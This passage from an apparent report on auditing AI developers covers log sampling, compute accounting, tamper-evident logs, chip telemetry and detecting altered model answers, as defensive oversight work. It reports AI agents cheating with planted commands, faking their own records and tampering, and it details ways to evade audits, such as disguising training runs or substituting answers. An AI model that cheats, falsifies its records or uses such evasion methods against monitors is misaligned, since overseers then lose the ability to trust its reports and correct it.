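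The auditor also can't rely on an AI judge's error rate from another study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these rates can depend on the transcripts the judge reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another.

A practical way to measure sensitivity, the share of bad transcripts that readers find, is to plant known cases. The auditor copies real transcripts from the audit, inserts bad behaviour into some of the copies, mixes the copies with the other transcripts and counts how many of the altered ones the readers find. This avoids having to collect enough real cases. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed bad transcripts to measure sensitivity properly, and if 10% of transcripts were bad, people would have had to read about 1,000 to find them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test that inserted cheating commands into real transcripts.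 GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading in the July investigation, found about 69% of the cheating commands, and nearly half of the commands it flagged were innocent.

Planted cases that are too obvious will make the readers look more accurate than they are. When Mohl and colleagues told agents to announce that they had seen the answers, the AI readers almost always noticed, but agents that had the answers without that instruction rarely gave clear signs of it. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of behaviour that the auditor has thought of. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search their transcripts for deception, and it missed that agents had been faking parts of their own records. After coming across examples, they searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 cases. Even that search missed the tampering by the agent that had set up the message board.

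### Spending the sample where the risk is

A simple random sample gives every record the same chance of selection. An auditor who has reason to think some records are riskier can divide the logs into groups, or strata, and sample the riskier strata more heavily.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. Agents with internet access produced 1,000 of the transcripts, including 80 of the bad ones. A simple random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one bad transcript. If the auditor instead samples 40 from the internet group and 10 from the rest, the chance rises to about 97%. A simple random sample would need more than 300 transcripts to match that. But if the developer anticipates this approach and keeps all the bad transcripts out of the internet group, the same split has only an 11% chance. The auditor should therefore also sample a fair number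 of transcripts that look harmless.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests which runs to check first, including those that hit tool errors or token or message limits, those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and those in which an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In the arms-control literature on inspections, inspectors also concentrate their effort where cheating would bring the most benefit, and a clever cheat concentrates there too.

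Some records are too important to sample. Under *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, auditors of listed American companies examine every item for which a sampling error would be unacceptable and sample only from the rest. At an AI developer, the items to examine in full would include the approval file for each major release and the log of every serious incident.

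An auditor who samples some groups of logs more heavily than others needs to weight the results to estimate how common a problem is. In the example above, each sampled transcript from the internet group stands for 25 transcripts (1,000 divided by 40), and each one from the other group stands for 900. Mohl and colleagues weighted their results this way after deliberately checking more of the transcripts that the AI readers had flagged. The weighting works only if every record had a known, nonzero chance of selection, so an auditor who reads only suspicious records cannot estimate how common the problem is among the rest.

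A sample is more likely to reveal a problem if it is spread across many runs, because records from the same run tend to be alike. Suppose 1% of runs are bad, and every record in a bad run shows it. An auditor who draws one record from each of 300 runs has a 95% chance of finding a problem. Drawing ten records from each of 30 runs gives only a 26% chance, because the other nine records from each run add nothing. In real runs, records are only partly alike. When estimating a rate, statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of records per run and r measures how alike those records are, from 0 to 1. With ten records per run and r at 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 records are worth about 55 independent ones.

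### What a small sample says about a rate

Finding one bad record is much easier than estimating how common bad records are. To see how far one leading agent's influence had spread in the July incident, Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to it. The best estimate from this sample is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 49%. For the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, that interval corresponds to between about 180 and 590 agents.

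A sample of 100 with 30 positive results would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way takes a sample of about 320 agents. The interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it means reading four times as much.

When the investigators tested their own evidence, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, so the true share could have been anywhere between 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, which narrowed the range to about 20% to 30%, before any allowance for missed matches. In the final test, the investigators found the probable author of 99 out of 100 messages, which gives an interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. Their conclusion that their agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity goes slightly further than this sample alone supports.

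### What accounting standards require

Neither of the two main sampling standards in financial auditing, the American PCAOB standard and the international ISA 530, prescribes a number of records. Both let auditors use statistics or their own judgement, and auditors work out the sample size from the error rate they will tolerate and the risk they will accept of being wrong. The PCAOB standard gives 5% or less as a reasonable tolerable rate for an auditor who will rely heavily on a company's internal checks, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. If the auditor recognises every error in the records sampled, finding none in 59 records rules out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and finding none in 29 rules out a rate of 10% or more.

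These rates suit routine paperwork, where one missing signature in twenty does limited harm, but they are far too high for dangerous behaviour by AI agents. Assuming there were 30,000 agents, the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below a 5% tolerable rate.

The standards are stricter about records that the auditor cannot examine. Under ISA 530, a selected item counts as an error if the auditor cannot test it in any suitable way. Under the American standard, the auditor may leave an item unexamined if counting it as an error would not change the conclusion, but should also consider whether the reason for the gap raises concerns about fraud or management's integrity. An auditor of an AI company could sensibly count a missing transcript as an error and also consider why it is missing, since it is worrying if a developer loses a transcript only after the auditor selects it.

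The accounting rules for choosing a sample are too relaxed for AI audits. Both standards accept haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without using a system or random numbers. People are bad at choosing randomly, so a developer that has been through several audits could learn an auditor's habits. Using random numbers would avoid this with almost no extra effort.

### Sampling as a deterrent

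An auditor can deter concealment without catching every case if the developer thinks the chance of being caught is too high. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting and environmental monitoring.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) sets out a simple inspection game in which a state that keeps to a treaty gains and loses nothing. A state that cheats gains d if it goes undetected and incurs a penalty b if the inspector catches it. With a detection chance of D, its average gain from cheating is (1 − D) × d − D × b. This is positive when d is greater than D × (b + d), so concealment is worthwhile on average if the gain exceeds the detection chance times the total loss from being caught, which is the penalty plus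 the forgone gain.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a problem and releasing its model on time, and that 1% of its records would show the problem. The sample needed to make hiding it unprofitable depends on the penalty:

| Penalty if caught | Detection chance needed | Records to read |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 33% | 41 |
| $10 million | 83% | 179 |
| $2.5 million | 95% | 303 |

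Even a modest sample can deter a developer from misleading the auditor if the penalty is heavy, but if the penalty is small, the auditor has to be nearly certain of catching the developer. AI audits are currently close to the second case, because a developer that misleads a voluntary auditor risks mainly embarrassment and lost business.

The table also assumes that the developer does not try to confine the problem to fewer records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a cheat facing a random sample does best by concentrating the cheating in as few places as possible. If the developer in the example has 10,000 records and confines the problem to 10 of them instead of 100, a sample of 303 will catch it only about 26% of the time, and the penalty would have to be around $140 million to deter the developer.

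Avenhaus also applies the model to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. In theory, passengers have nothing to gain from dodging the fare once the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures in Munich came close to this. Yet the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before they could check tickets. A company could similarly evade an auditor who always visits in the same week and asks for the same kinds of log.

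Under the model, the auditor also has a reason to announce some things in advance. Inspections sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector decides each time whether to inspect, and expects everyone to be honest, inspecting looks like a waste, so the inspector is tempted to skip it and the other side is tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this by always inspecting and committing publicly to how easily a result will trigger an alarm. Honest behaviour then becomes a stable outcome. An AI auditor could similarly publish its sample size and what will count as a finding, and keep only the selection of logs unpredictable.

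Deterrence doesn't prevent honest omissions, because people who don't know they have left something out aren't weighing gains against penalties. It may also fail when an employee hides a record to protect a bonus or meet a deadline, since the employee would bear little of the company's penalty.

### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a well-drawn sample has learned something, but how much depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's logs hold a problem affecting at least 1% of records, and reads enough of them to have a 95% chance of catching it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem exists despite the clean sample is

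(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

The numerator is the probability that the problem exists and the sample missed it, and 0.90 is the probability that the problem doesn't exist. Checking about 300 records reduces the probability of a problem from 10% to 0.6%, a large reduction for a sample of that size.

It depends on the bad records having been in the sampling frame, the full list from which the auditor draws. If the problem exists and there is an even chance that its records were never on the list, the sample will miss it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%. Suspicion then falls only to

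(0.10 × 0.525) / (0.10 × 0.525 + 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

Reading more records hardly helps. Even if the auditor read every record on the list and recognised every bad one, suspicion would still be about 5.3%. The clean sample is even less reassuring to someone who distrusts the developer more. If suspicion starts at 50%, the sample lowers it to about 5% if the list is certainly complete, but only to about 34% if there is an even chance that the bad records are missing from it.

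Under the PCAOB standard for financial audits, an auditor who wants to find omitted items must sample from a source that would include them. For example, to look for unrecorded sales, the auditor starts with the shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears in the accounts. An AI auditor could start with the bills for computing time and look for a record of the training run behind each one.

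## How can an auditor tell whether records are missing?

A sample drawn from the developer's list of records cannot include a record that the list omits. To find missing records, the auditor needs to compare the list with another source that should cover the same events, ideally one that the developer's staff did not write and cannot easily change. Accountants call this reconciliation.

### Comparing independent records

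Most work at an AI company leaves traces in several systems, often controlled by different people. In the earlier example of the undisclosed virus test, if an executive removed the results from the folder of safety tests, an auditor could still look for traces of the test in other systems.

| Source | What might remain of the test |
|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns work to chips | A numbered entry with a start time and the name of whoever submitted the job |
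| Storage system | Result files, or a note that someone deleted them |
| Billing | A charge to the safety team's budget, or an invoice from the biologists who graded the answers |
| Access records | The accounts that loaded the unreleased model that day |
| Staff calendars | A meeting to discuss the results |

The executive would have to remove the evidence from all five sources, probably with help from the people who run them. Honest omissions are easier to spot because nobody has altered the other sources.

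Two lists also let the auditor estimate how many records appear on neither. Suppose the scheduler shows 400 safety tests and the storage system holds results from 300, with 240 tests on both lists. Storage therefore holds 60% of the scheduler's tests. If it holds the same share of all tests, its 300 results imply about 500 tests in total. The two lists together cover only 460, so about 40 tests are probably on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals they catch twice. The method assumes that the two systems lose records independently. Deleting tests from both lists makes the estimate too low, so an auditor who suspects deliberate hiding should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

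A simpler check is to look for gaps in numbered records. If a list of jobs jumps from number 48,211 to 48,214, two entries are missing, and the auditor can ask about each. Many gaps are innocent, since cancelled jobs may use up numbers too. But an unbroken sequence is only weak evidence that the records are complete, because a company can delete entries from the end of the list, or run jobs on a system the auditor doesn't know about, without leaving a gap.

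Auditors should also trace from decisions to records and from records to decisions. They can take the minutes of the meeting that approved a release and look for the log of each test mentioned, to see whether the evidence for the decision exists. They can then pick tests at random from the scheduler and check whether the results reached the meeting. Only this second check can reveal a failed test that nobody showed to the people deciding. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that an international auditing standard separates completeness from occurrence (whether recorded events really happened).

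Zhao describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's log lists three such emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record shows which program sent the email. In another case, the firm has lost an hour of its approval records while moving data between storage systems. The missing records may have included the approval for an email, so an auditor should report the loss itself as a failure but should not report the email as unapproved.

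If a firm claims that every email its agent sent was approved, an auditor can disprove the claim by finding one email without an approval, as long as the approval records are complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. The agent's own log cannot provide that evidence, since it would look the same whether or not the agent had left out an unapproved email.

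### Who keeps the other record?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outside record helps when harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, also write the agents' logs. None of the sixteen harnesses examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejects a model's reply if it contains several actions, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the logs lacked actions that the model had tried to take, though nothing in those logs looked wrong.

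The researchers kept their own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started, and the files it changed, then compared it with the harness's log. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log had been invented or changed. In a test whose rules were fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The best AI reader, given only the log, noticed about half of the alterations in a similar set.

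In an audit of an AI developer, it is hard to find someone other than the developer to keep the ledger. Dai and colleagues could check their ledger against copies stored by the model's supplier, and all 708 calls to the model matched. When the audited company supplies the model itself, there is no such outside copy. The auditor would have to keep the ledger or use records from companies that have their own reasons to keep good ones, such as cloud providers, electricity suppliers and chip sellers.

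### Compute accounting

Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from anyone who knows how many chips the developer has. Comparing that capacity with the developer's declared uses, known as compute accounting, can therefore reveal an undeclared training run.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days.

1. The auditor calculates the capacity. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, so the developer had 50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million of them.
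2. The developer lists its uses: 55 million chip-hours for training, 28 million for serving customers and 14 million for experiments and tests. The auditor checks a sample of these jobs.
3. The auditor measures how long chips stood idle or awaited repair, and finds 8 million chip-hours.
4. Together these come to 105 million, which leaves 3 million unexplained.

Each chip provides 2,160 chip-hours in 90 days, so the missing 3 million equal about 1,390 chips running all quarter.

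The auditor must then judge whether the missing chip time is enough to matter. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator's main argument is that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for converting chip time into computing work: peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the missing time amounts to about 4 × 10^24 operations. A US executive order in force until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many. The gap is therefore too small to hide the training of a leading model, but more than large enough to hide retraining an existing model for a dangerous purpose.

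It is also large enough to hide the virus test. If the test ran on eight chips for ten hours, it used 80 chip-hours, which is less than a millionth of the developer's capacity and too little for any plausible improvement in compute accounting to detect.

### How measurement error hides a gap

If the auditor's total is uncertain by 3%, or 3.24 million chip-hours, the uncertainty is larger than the gap. The auditor cannot tell whether 1,390 chips were used for a secret project all quarter or the arithmetic was slightly off. A developer that knows the auditor accepts differences of up to 3% can, in effect, use 1,500 chips without accounting for them.

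Random errors in the auditor's estimates mostly cancel when the estimates are added up. If the estimates for 100 equal-sized jobs are each off by about 3%, some too high and some too low, the total is off by only about 0.3%. An error that pushes every estimate in the same direction does not cancel.

Counting chip-hours is fairly easy, but finding out how many a declared job needed is much harder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. A developer could therefore overstate the time a job took and use the difference for something else. To guard against this, the auditor can calculate how long the declared job's operations would take at the best realistic efficiency. The result depends heavily on the efficiency the auditor assumes. If the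 auditor assumes 40% of peak speed and calculates that the declared training needed 55 million chip-hours, but the developer's engineers actually reached 42%, the training took only 52.4 million. The auditor would miss the other 2.6 million, which were free for other work.

Some variation in training speed is beyond anyone's control. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A dishonest developer could also pad its code with useless operations so that a small job seems to need more time.

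An auditor can shrink the unexplained part without measuring every job precisely. Some chips have network connections too slow for a large training run, so the auditor can rule them out without knowing what they were running. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can check the sum of the jobs against the hours it billed. Idle time needs checking too, since a developer could report busy chips as idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching secure processors to chips, which could confirm whether the chips were idle or offline.

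### Tamper-evident logs

Reconciliation is of little use if the developer can rewrite its own records to match the other source. Tamper-evident logs make rewriting detectable. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a sequence number and contains the hash of the entry before it. The entry's own hash depends on all of this, so every entry is tied to the whole history before it. Here is a log with three entries and hashes shortened to two characters:

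| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virus test starts | none | 7f |
| 2 | Model gives usable instructions | 7f | c2 |
| 3 | Virus test ends | c2 | 9a |

Suppose an engineer changes entry 2 to "Model refuses". Its hash changes to, say, 41, which no longer matches the c2 in entry 3, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. But the engineer can also replace c2 with 41 in entry 3, which changes that entry's hash to d8 and makes the log consistent again. The only difference an outsider could notice is that the log ends in d8 instead of 9a.

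The developer therefore has to commit to the latest hash by sending it to the auditor or publishing it in a register that nobody can edit. An auditor who received 9a on the day of the test will know that the log ending in d8 is not the original. The auditor also needs to know how many entries there were. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if the engineer deletes entry 3, the first two still pass the check.

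A commitment protects only the records made before it, so if the developer publishes a hash every midnight, an engineer has until midnight to rewrite the day's entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a log under the operator's control still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Hourly commitments to an outsider would have helped the July investigators, who could not fully verify their copy of the message board.

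Even with outside commitments, a hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the developer committed to them, not that the log is complete or true. If the engineer switches off logging before the virus test and switches it on again afterwards, the log will have no entry for the test and the chain will still pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system of this kind for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Dai and colleagues showed the same limit in practice. They made a harness leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs, but the comparison with their outside ledger exposed all 28.

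### Proving how a model was trained

In compute accounting, the auditor has to check that declared training runs happened as described. Proof-of-training schemes aim to let the auditor do this without repeating the whole run. Most rely on rerunning randomly chosen sealed steps, so the developer has to save the model's state at intervals, along with the data and settings for each step.

Honest reruns often give slightly different results because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens with the second 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts and may add them in a different order each time,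 and the small differences can add up over many steps. If an auditor has to allow for these differences, a cheat can hide some changes within that allowance.

In 2026 several groups got around this by forcing the chips to do the arithmetic the same way every time. *ReplayAudit*, the system for checking outsourced training, did this when adapting existing models to new data, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) did it when training a small model from scratch. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead records a short fingerprint of the model at every step and reruns only a few randomly chosen steps.

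| Scheme | Largest test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *ReplayAudit* | Adapting a model with 14 billion parameters | About 9–13% slower in tests at 7 billion |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Full initial training of a model with 1.6 billion parameters | Some loss of speed |
| Liu and Sharma | A run with 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% slower, with up to 11% more memory |

*ReplayAudit* reran 2,100 steps, and all of them matched the originals exactly. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, released their model with all its training data and saved states. Anyone can therefore rerun a step on an ordinary computer, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run. This openness suits a research model, but a commercial developer would want to keep its data and methods secret.

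These results are encouraging, but the models tested are small. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in the table. Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program that runs alongside training and signs the records. This is a strong assumption when the developer's models can find and exploit software flaws.

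An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about it, so the auditor would not need to see the model or the data. But proving training this way is slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, an earlier system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the time to between 17 and 31 seconds a step by proving changes only to a small set of added parameters. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well the finished model performs on data that the auditor chooses. By adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, they estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but their proof doesn't show how the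 developer trained the model.

Even a perfect proof of training covers only the run the developer declared. It cannot show that the developer didn't train another model on other chips, so it supports compute accounting but cannot replace it.

### Watching the chips

An auditor can also measure what chips are doing without seeing the model or the data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to recognise AI training. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. When they disguised training in ways the classifier had not seen, it still caught most attempts, but its detection rate against the hardest group was between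 43% and 87%. These figures hold only if the developer cannot fake the readings, and preventing that would require new security features.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Five seconds of measurements were enough to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For three of them, their classifier caught at least 99% of attempts, even when it had not been trained on that method. It caught only 48–88% of attempts using the fourth, but at least 98% after they added a rule. They tested only one chip, and an auditor would need physical access and a way to protect the probes from tampering.

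Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms in a large data centre. If an auditor checked each of 50,000 chips once, and none was training a model, a classifier with a 3.06% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,530 of them. That is more than the 1,390 chips in the compute accounting example. Repeated checks would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier always mistook certain kinds of work for training.

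Sensors of this kind also don't show what a model is being used for. The classifier wouldn't distinguish the virus test from any other use of a model.

### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked for decades that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It considers a state's declaration correct if the declared material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has no undeclared material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts from this distinction and separates the task of checking declared computing from that of looking for undeclared computing.

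Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct, measuring declared material at declared sites and comparing the results with the state's accounts. Iraq accepted these inspections throughout the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, where they had been checking declared material.

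The IAEA then began looking for undeclared activity as well. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that accept it also have to report activities that don't involve declared material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of secret work. The protocol must now be in force in a state before the agency will conclude that all of that state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

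An AI auditor who accounts for every chip-hour in a developer's declared data centres could still miss undeclared computing, much as the inspectors at Tuwaitha before 1991 missed undeclared nuclear work. The figure of 50,000 chips in the example comes from the developer, which might also use chips through a subsidiary, a partner or an unlisted cloud account. The auditor could ask chip sellers and cloud providers to confirm what they supplied, as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances. The right to visit sites that the developer has not listed would also help.

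Nuclear inspectors face the problem of measurement error too. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody has moved the material. If the accounts are still unclear, inspectors can remeasure the whole stock, though this is slow and expensive. An AI auditor can't remeasure last quarter's chip-hours, because a chip keeps no lasting trace of what it computed, so the auditor has to arrange independent measurements before the work starts.

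## Can an auditor tell whether a model's answers or test results were altered?

An auditor with complete records can still be misled if the developer altered what the model appeared to do. It could let the auditor test a more cautious model than the one customers use, replace some answers before the auditor reads them, or change the scores afterwards.

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Software in the cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable equipment and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators investigated the discrepancy, and the company admitted the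 deception in September 2015. The official laboratories had measured correctly and had tested the same cars that customers drove, but the fraud came to light through measurements taken outside the test.

### Fooling an auditor who can only ask questions

Researchers first studied this problem in systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Making an unfair system look fair is called fairwashing. A common fairness test compares the approval rates of two groups, and the system passes if the gap is below a set limit.

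A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, half from each group, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two changes are enough. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proves the general rule.

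*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single audit channel cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness limit, no matter how many questions the auditor asks. The proof assumes that the company knows which queries come from the auditor and what the auditor is measuring, so it can answer those queries from a second, fairer model. The auditor needs an outside source to detect the switch.

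Other researchers get better results by making stronger assumptions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a framework in which the company always gives the same answer to the same question and the auditor knows what type of model it uses. The auditor keeps asking questions until all the models that fit the answers have nearly the same fairness gap, so the company can't change the conclusion much without contradicting its earlier answers. Neither assumption suits a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time and is so flexible that its past answers rule out little. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor instead compares the answers with those a plausible model would give. According to Godinot and colleagues, this works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

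Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which answers the auditor checks. The company answers a long list of questions in advance, and the auditor looks up some of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone reads. Because the company doesn't know which answers matter, it has to change many more to pass. If the list has 2,000 applications and the auditor reads 400, then by their formula, changing 220 answers gives the company a 95% chance of passing. Fewer changes can be enough. If about half of each group is approved, roughly 85 would probably do.

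The auditor also plants a few applications whose true answers are already known, for example from the company's public service. If the company changes m of n answers, and each of k planted cases has a chance q of escaping its notice, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

With five planted cases and q at 0.8, the auditor has a 2% chance of catching two changes in 400 answers. The chance rises to 16% for 85 changes in 2,000 answers and to 37% for 220 changes. In the researchers' experiments, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But the chance of detection remained very small on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of the cases, even with 50 planted cases.

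### What an auditor gains by seeing inside the model

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that each take five numbers and answer yes or no. They then simulated a dishonest developer that receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. To make this hard to spot, the developer chose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

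The simulated auditor used a probe, a small neural network that takes a query and the reported response as input and predicts whether they match. The researchers trained probes on about 1,050 of the classifiers, using one honest and one manipulated response to each query, and tested them on about 240 other classifiers with 320 new queries. They varied the number of training queries per classifier from 1 to 1,400, the size of the probe, and how much of the classifier's internal workings the auditor could access.

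Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They report the average gain from each step in access, and adding up the gains gives the approximate scores in the last column.

| What the auditor sees | Average gain | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
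| The yes-or-no answer | None | 0.50 |
| Also the logit, the raw number behind the answer | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer, nearest the output | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
| Also the first hidden layer, nearest the input | 0.05 | 0.69 |

A probe given only the answer did no better than chance, however many queries the auditor made or however large the probe was. The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains traces of the input that later layers lose. The table's averages include probes trained on a single query per classifier, which performed close to chance, so a well-resourced auditor would do better than those averages. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier improved the results only slightly.

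A score of 0.69 is modest. If the probe's ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor who accepts false alarms on 5% of honest responses would catch about 17% of the manipulated ones. That could still expose widespread manipulation, because 100 altered responses would raise about 17 alarms and 100 honest ones about 5. A careless developer is much easier to catch. When the simulated developer reported the response to the nearest input with the opposite answer, the logits were suspiciously close to zero, and an auditor could detect the manipulation almost perfectly from the logits alone.

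### How far small classifiers can speak for frontier models

Each of these classifiers has 865 parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Two features of the experiment matter more than this difference in size.

The probe learned from about a thousand similar models with known examples of manipulation, but an auditor of an AI company would have only a few models and probably no confirmed examples. Goyal and colleagues intend their framework for researchers in a controlled setting, who can use its results to advise on how much access auditors need.

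A second limitation is that the simulated developer cheated by running the right model on the wrong input, so the hidden layers didn't match the query. A developer that substituted a safer model could run it on the right input and hand over all its layers, which would match. Auditors with access to a model's internals therefore still need to check that it is the right model.

Swapped answers would often be easier to spot in a language model, because an answer to a different question is usually off topic. But a refusal fits almost any dangerous question, so if a developer replaced a harmful answer with a refusal, the auditor could tell as little from the text as from the yes-or-no answers.

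Goyal and colleagues also trained probes to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the benefit of access to the models' internals came from the layer nearest the output. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other types. Lie detection is a different task, but a probe trained to spot one way of altering answers would probably also do poorly on a method it had not seen. The experiment supports the general conclusion, also implied by the earlier theory, that answers alone are not enough. However, the scores in the table shouldn't be used to predict how an audit of a frontier model would go.

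### Rerunning the developer's evaluations

The most direct way to check a test result is to repeat the test. The auditor draws a random sample of test items from records that the developer has already sealed in a tamper-evident log. Rescoring the recorded answers will reveal altered scores and doesn't require access to the model. Asking the model the same questions again can reveal altered answers.

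Language models vary their answers, so some results will change on a rerun even if the records are honest. But about as many passes should turn into failures as failures into passes. Suppose the auditor reruns 200 items and 12 results change. If the records are honest, the chance that all 12 go from pass to fail is 1 in 4,096. Such a rerun shows that the reported results are too good, and the auditor has to find out why. The developer may have altered the answers, or it may have run the test several times and reported the best run.

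The auditor should add new items of the same kind, in case the developer trained the model on the old ones. The rerun should also happen where the developer can't interfere. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the auditor and the developer load the test and the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory. The hardware then certifies what it ran, and users can check the published result. The paper describes a prototype run with Llama 3.1, an open model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this approach is fast but requires trust in the chip maker and the design of the protected area.

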